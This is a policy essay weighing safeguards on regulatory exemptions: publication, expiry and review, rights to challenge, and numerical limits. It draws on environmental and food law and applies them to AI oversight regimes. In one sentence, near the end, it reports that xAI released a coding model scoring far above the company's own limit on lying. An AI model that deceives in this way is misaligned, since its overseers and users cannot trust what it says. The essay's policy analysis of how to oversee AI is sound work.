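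Outside evaluators of AI models are also short of time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Better access would help evaluators find dangerous abilities that a quick test misses. It would also risk leaks and take up the developer's staff time, though Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries can handle both problems. For minor updates, they suggest a lighter evaluation in which evaluators can question the model but have little other access. This seems a better way to reduce the burden of review than the EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" rule, which lets a developer drop independent evaluation of a risk altogether.

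### Publication

Publishing exemptions lets competitors, journalists and neighbours look for mistakes that a regulator would miss. It also gives an auditor a complete list from which to draw a random sample.

In food law, FDA posts the notices it receives from companies, along with its replies, which let researchers work out who had judged the safety of 451 ingredients. For ingredients that companies never reported to FDA, even the total number is a guess with a threefold range. Publication exposed conflicts of interest but did much less to end them. FDA issued guidance on expert panels nine years after the study, and the guidance is not binding.

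The main example under NEPA is the Department of Energy (DOE), which adopted a policy in 2009 of posting its documented exclusion decisions online. In 1983 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) had told agencies not to write extra paperwork just to record that they had excluded an action, but in 2010 it changed its advice and held up DOE's policy as a model.

DOE posts its exclusions but doesn't use them sparingly. In the Clean Air Task Force's sample, they made up a larger share of DOE's energy-related reviews than of the Bureau of Land Management's. That comparison probably overstates DOE's relative use, because posted exclusions are easier to count than those kept in an agency's files. The shares also don't measure how many exclusions were wrong. Measuring that would take random audits at DOE and at an agency that doesn't post its exclusions. Without such audits, the evidence that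 publication limits wrong exemptions under NEPA is weak, though publication clearly makes them easier to find.

A published entry is also of limited use if it leaves out the reasons for the exemption. FDA's proposal would let companies file a short form for ingredients that they had declared GRAS and were already selling. The form would require the ingredient's name, its uses and proof that it was on sale before the rule, but not an explanation of why it is safe. Ronholm and Hansen call this a loophole. EU legislators similarly kept the register of exempt AI systems but removed the summary of each company's grounds for exemption. In both cases outsiders can learn that an exemption exists but cannot tell from the entry whether it is justified. FDA could at least use its list to decide which ingredients to check first.

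California gives an agency that wants its project to go ahead a reason to announce an exemption, even if nobody is enforcing a duty to do so. Under the California Environmental Quality Act, the state's counterpart to NEPA, an agency that decides a project is exempt can file a public notice of exemption. Opponents generally have 35 days to sue if the agency files the notice and 180 days if it doesn't. For a developer who loses $100,000 for each month of legal uncertainty (an invented figure), the shorter deadline is worth nearly half a million dollars.

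However, opponents have only five weeks to spot the notice, find a lawyer and file suit. Phoenix took more than eight months to sue over its new flight paths, even though residents could hear the jets. The rule may also make exemptions more attractive, because one that nobody notices in time becomes very hard to challenge. It should lead to more public notices, but it is much less clear whether it leads to fewer wrong exemptions. Testing that would mean following similar projects with and without a notice to see how many caused harm.

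Publication also costs money. FDA estimates that the proposed rule for food would cost about $10.5 million a year, with a range of $4.1 million to $24.6 million, mostly for preparing and reading notices. That is roughly three cents per American, but FDA expects each affected small firm to pay between $7,800 and $53,100, which is a lot for some of them. FDA could not quantify the benefits because it lacks data on how much illness unapproved additives cause.

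### Expiry and periodic review

An exemption that made sense when it was written may stop making sense as technology changes. With an expiry date, the exemption ends unless the agency decides to renew it. Periodic reviews are a weaker safeguard, because the exemption continues if a review is late.

After the Macondo spill, the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) recommended that agencies review their categorical exclusions at least every seven years, starting with the oldest and those most likely to cause harm. On that schedule, agencies would have reviewed every exclusion by the end of 2017 and again by the end of 2024. Some commenters had asked CEQ to leave existing exclusions alone, and others had proposed intervals from two to ten years. CEQ promised to oversee the reviews.

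There appears to be no public tally of how many did, and the fragments of evidence are discouraging:

- The Interior Department opened a review of its offshore exclusions in October 2010, and its page on the review still listed no outcome in April 2024.
- In 2020 CEQ found that all the exclusions agencies had on their books on 14 September of that year were consistent with its new regulations, according to *Categorical Exclusions: Development and Application*, a chapter in a legal reference work. A single finding covered some 2,000 exclusions, so it can't have involved a fresh look at the evidence for each.
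- The Institute for Progress, which wants more exclusions, complains that agencies let theirs stagnate.

This doesn't prove that agencies ignored the advice, since some may have done careful reviews without publicizing them. CEQ dropped the schedule in April 2026, so there will be no third round.

Reviews can also widen an exemption. The first example CEQ gave in 2010 was an exclusion so narrow that nobody used it, and CEQ said the agency should consider expanding it. That is reasonable, but it means a completed review isn't evidence that the rule was tightened.

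The only serious review of the GRAS list began after research in the late 1960s raised doubts about cyclamate salts, a class of sweeteners that FDA had considered GRAS. The President ordered the review, and independent scientists worked on it until 1982. GAO found that FDA had not systematically reconsidered GRAS ingredients since the 1980s. FDA's regulations require it to reconsider an ingredient's status as new evidence emerges, but they set no deadline. Consumer groups were already raising concerns about the trans fats in partially hydrogenated oils, but FDA did not withdraw the oils' GRAS status until 2015.

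No AI waiver is known to have lapsed, mainly because agencies have issued so few. The yearly recertification that OMB requires comes closest to an expiry date. In a September 2024 plan, the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, said it would track waivers and review them routinely, and that its Chief AI Officer could revoke one if new risks emerged. The plan set no end date for waivers, and the agency had not issued any.

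Even when AI exemptions had an end date, it was easy to change. The extra year that OMB gave some uses of AI was still running when M-25-21 moved the deadline to April 2026. An expiry date binds the agency that received the extension, but OMB could change it, and a date set by statute would be harder to change.

Reviewing exclusions on schedule would take fairly little staff time. Reviewing about 2,000 exclusions every seven years means roughly 290 reviews a year, or three or four for each of the 80-odd agencies. At two weeks of work each, about a dozen full-time staff could do it for the whole government. Automatic expiry could take far more work. If an agency forgot to renew an exclusion for harmless work, its staff would have to write an environmental assessment for every such project, which can take many months. As a compromise, an exclusion could lapse only after a public warning and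 a few months' grace. Expiry has the weakest evidence of the five features, because few regimes have really tried it.

### A right to challenge

If people harmed by a wrong exemption can challenge it in court, the agency has to consider them when it decides whether to exempt a project. Lawsuits have ended some bad exemptions under NEPA, but very few ordinary exemptions go to court.

The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 is a useful case because Congress added the right to sue later. The Act requires federal agencies to study how a new rule would affect small businesses and other small organisations. An agency can skip the study if its head certifies that the rule will not have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of them. No court could review that certification until 1996, when Congress passed the Small Business Regulatory Enforcement Fairness Act. A small business harmed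 by a rule can now sue over the certification, and the court can send the rule back to the agency and delay its enforcement against small businesses.

In 1996, agencies began to face the threat of lawsuits while the wording of the exemption stayed the same, which makes that year an unusually good date for a before-and-after comparison. The comparison should count how often each agency certified in the years on either side, and have someone re-examine a sample from both periods. A fall in certifications alone would not show that agencies had become more honest, since they might simply be writing studies to protect themselves. It is plausible that the legal change made them more honest, but that remains a guess.

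FDA's analysis of the food rule is an example of the modern version. FDA estimated that the rule would cost small firms more than 3% of their annual revenue and called that a significant impact, so it wrote the study instead of certifying. The small-business part takes up about a dozen pages and compares four alternatives. That seems like a modest amount of work, although FDA was already writing a long economic analysis for other reasons and might have done the same without the threat of a court challenge.

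A right to ask for a decision is much weaker than a right to sue. Anyone can petition FDA to reconsider an ingredient, and FDA is supposed to respond within 180 days, but it may answer that it needs more time. Of 11 petitions about GRAS ingredients filed from 2004 to 2008, FDA had decided one by the time of GAO's review.

For AI, almost all the power to challenge an exemption belongs to officials.

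| Exemption | Who can challenge it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A US agency decides that an AI use is not high-impact | OMB, which can ask for the decision | People affected may not know that AI was involved |
| A US agency waives a safeguard | OMB, which must get a report within 30 days | The public sees only a summary |
| A company declares a listed system not high-risk in the EU | National authorities, and anyone can complain to them | The public register will omit the company's grounds |
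| A developer treats a test as exempt research in the EU | For the most capable models, the AI Office | The developer need not declare that it used the exemption |
| A New York employer decides that its hiring software is not covered | The city's enforcement department | The employer need not record the decision |
| A developer reads its own safety framework narrowly, or uses a marginal-risk clause | California's Attorney General, if the developer broke its published framework | The framework may allow it, and the developer can rewrite the framework |
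| A developer uses the "similarly safe or safer" rule | The AI Office | The Office may not have tested the model |

None of these rules gives the person harmed a right to sue over the exemption itself, though other laws, such as those on discrimination, may help. Adding that right would do little on its own. Small firms can use the Regulatory Flexibility Act because agencies publish their rules in advance and trade associations read them. A job applicant rejected by software receives only a rejection email, so applicants would first have to be notified of the exemption before they could challenge it.

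Competitors and watchdog groups are better placed than applicants to challenge developers. The Midas Project spotted the problem with GPT-5.3-Codex by comparing OpenAI's framework with its report on the model. It could publicise the problem but could not make a regulator respond. A middle course would be to let such groups file a complaint that the Attorney General must answer within a fixed time, with reasons. The rule would need to exclude holding replies, which FDA can use to meet its deadline for answering petitions.

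Legal rights also serve people who want weaker protection. The oil and gas association in *Western Energy Alliance v. Salazar* used a procedural rule to defeat a tighter drilling policy. The Regulatory Flexibility Act is meant to protect small firms from the burden of regulation, so it often helps the firms that a rule restrains. If FDA had wrongly certified that the food rule spares small firms, an ingredient maker could have sued to delay it. The other drawback is that agencies write longer documents to defend against lawsuits, though judges will probably never read them.

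### Limits written as numbers

A limit such as "no more than five acres" leaves the exempting body less room for interpretation than a word such as "minor" or "routine", and an outsider can check it with a map. Environmental lawyers call setting such a limit "bounding" an exclusion.

Numerical limits keep their meaning over time better than words do. Congress wrote "generally recognized" with ingredients like oil and vinegar in mind, according to Pew, and companies have since applied the phrase to thousands of chemicals without any change to the text. The phrase "relatively untested deepwater" may have loosened in the same way, as more companies drilled there. A five-acre limit still means five acres 40 years later, and raising it requires an edit that leaves a public record. Scarlett invites agencies to raise or remove such limits when experience supports it, so numerical limits make exemption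 creep visible but don't prevent it.

A numerical cap can also limit an exemption to what the agency has studied. DOE, for example, could have capped its reactor exclusion at 300 megawatts of heat, the size of the largest reactor in its past reviews. Without a cap, outsiders have to judge DOE's argument about fuels and designs, which requires expertise in nuclear engineering.

Some evidence suggests that staff follow numerical limits. GAO's audit of the section 390 drilling exclusions listed no breach of the acreage limits, though staff repeatedly broke the rule of one well per decision. The most used of those exclusions had no acreage limit, however, so staff had fewer chances to break one. This evidence is weak at best, because the sample is small and the comparison is crude.

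A numerical limit is ineffective if it is too generous. The Ninth Circuit rejected the Forest Service's exclusion for thinning even though it was limited to 1,000 acres. A limit is also less effective if the body that wants the exemption sets it or can argue about what it covers, as xAI did when it released a coding model that scored far above the company's own limit on lying. FDA handles both problems in a programme for chemicals in food packaging. It can exempt a chemical if so little gets into food that it would make up no more than about 0.5 parts per billion of a person's diet. The company has to request the exemption, and FDA checks the figure. FDA now proposes to extend the programme to substances used in food itself.

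The main drawback of a numerical limit is that its exact value is arbitrary. Under a five-acre limit, a harmless project on 5.1 acres needs a study, while a damaging one on 4.9 acres of wetland may not, unless staff also look for extraordinary circumstances. Developers can also shrink or split their projects to fit. An auditor could detect this by counting projects by size. If 60 covered between 4.5 and 5 acres and only 10 covered between 5 and 5.5, developers would almost certainly be sizing projects to stay within the limit. Shrinking a project does have some benefit, since a developer who gives up half an acre to avoid a study also disturbs half an acre less. AI developers can similarly train a model just below a computing threshold, but using less computing power may not make the model any safer.
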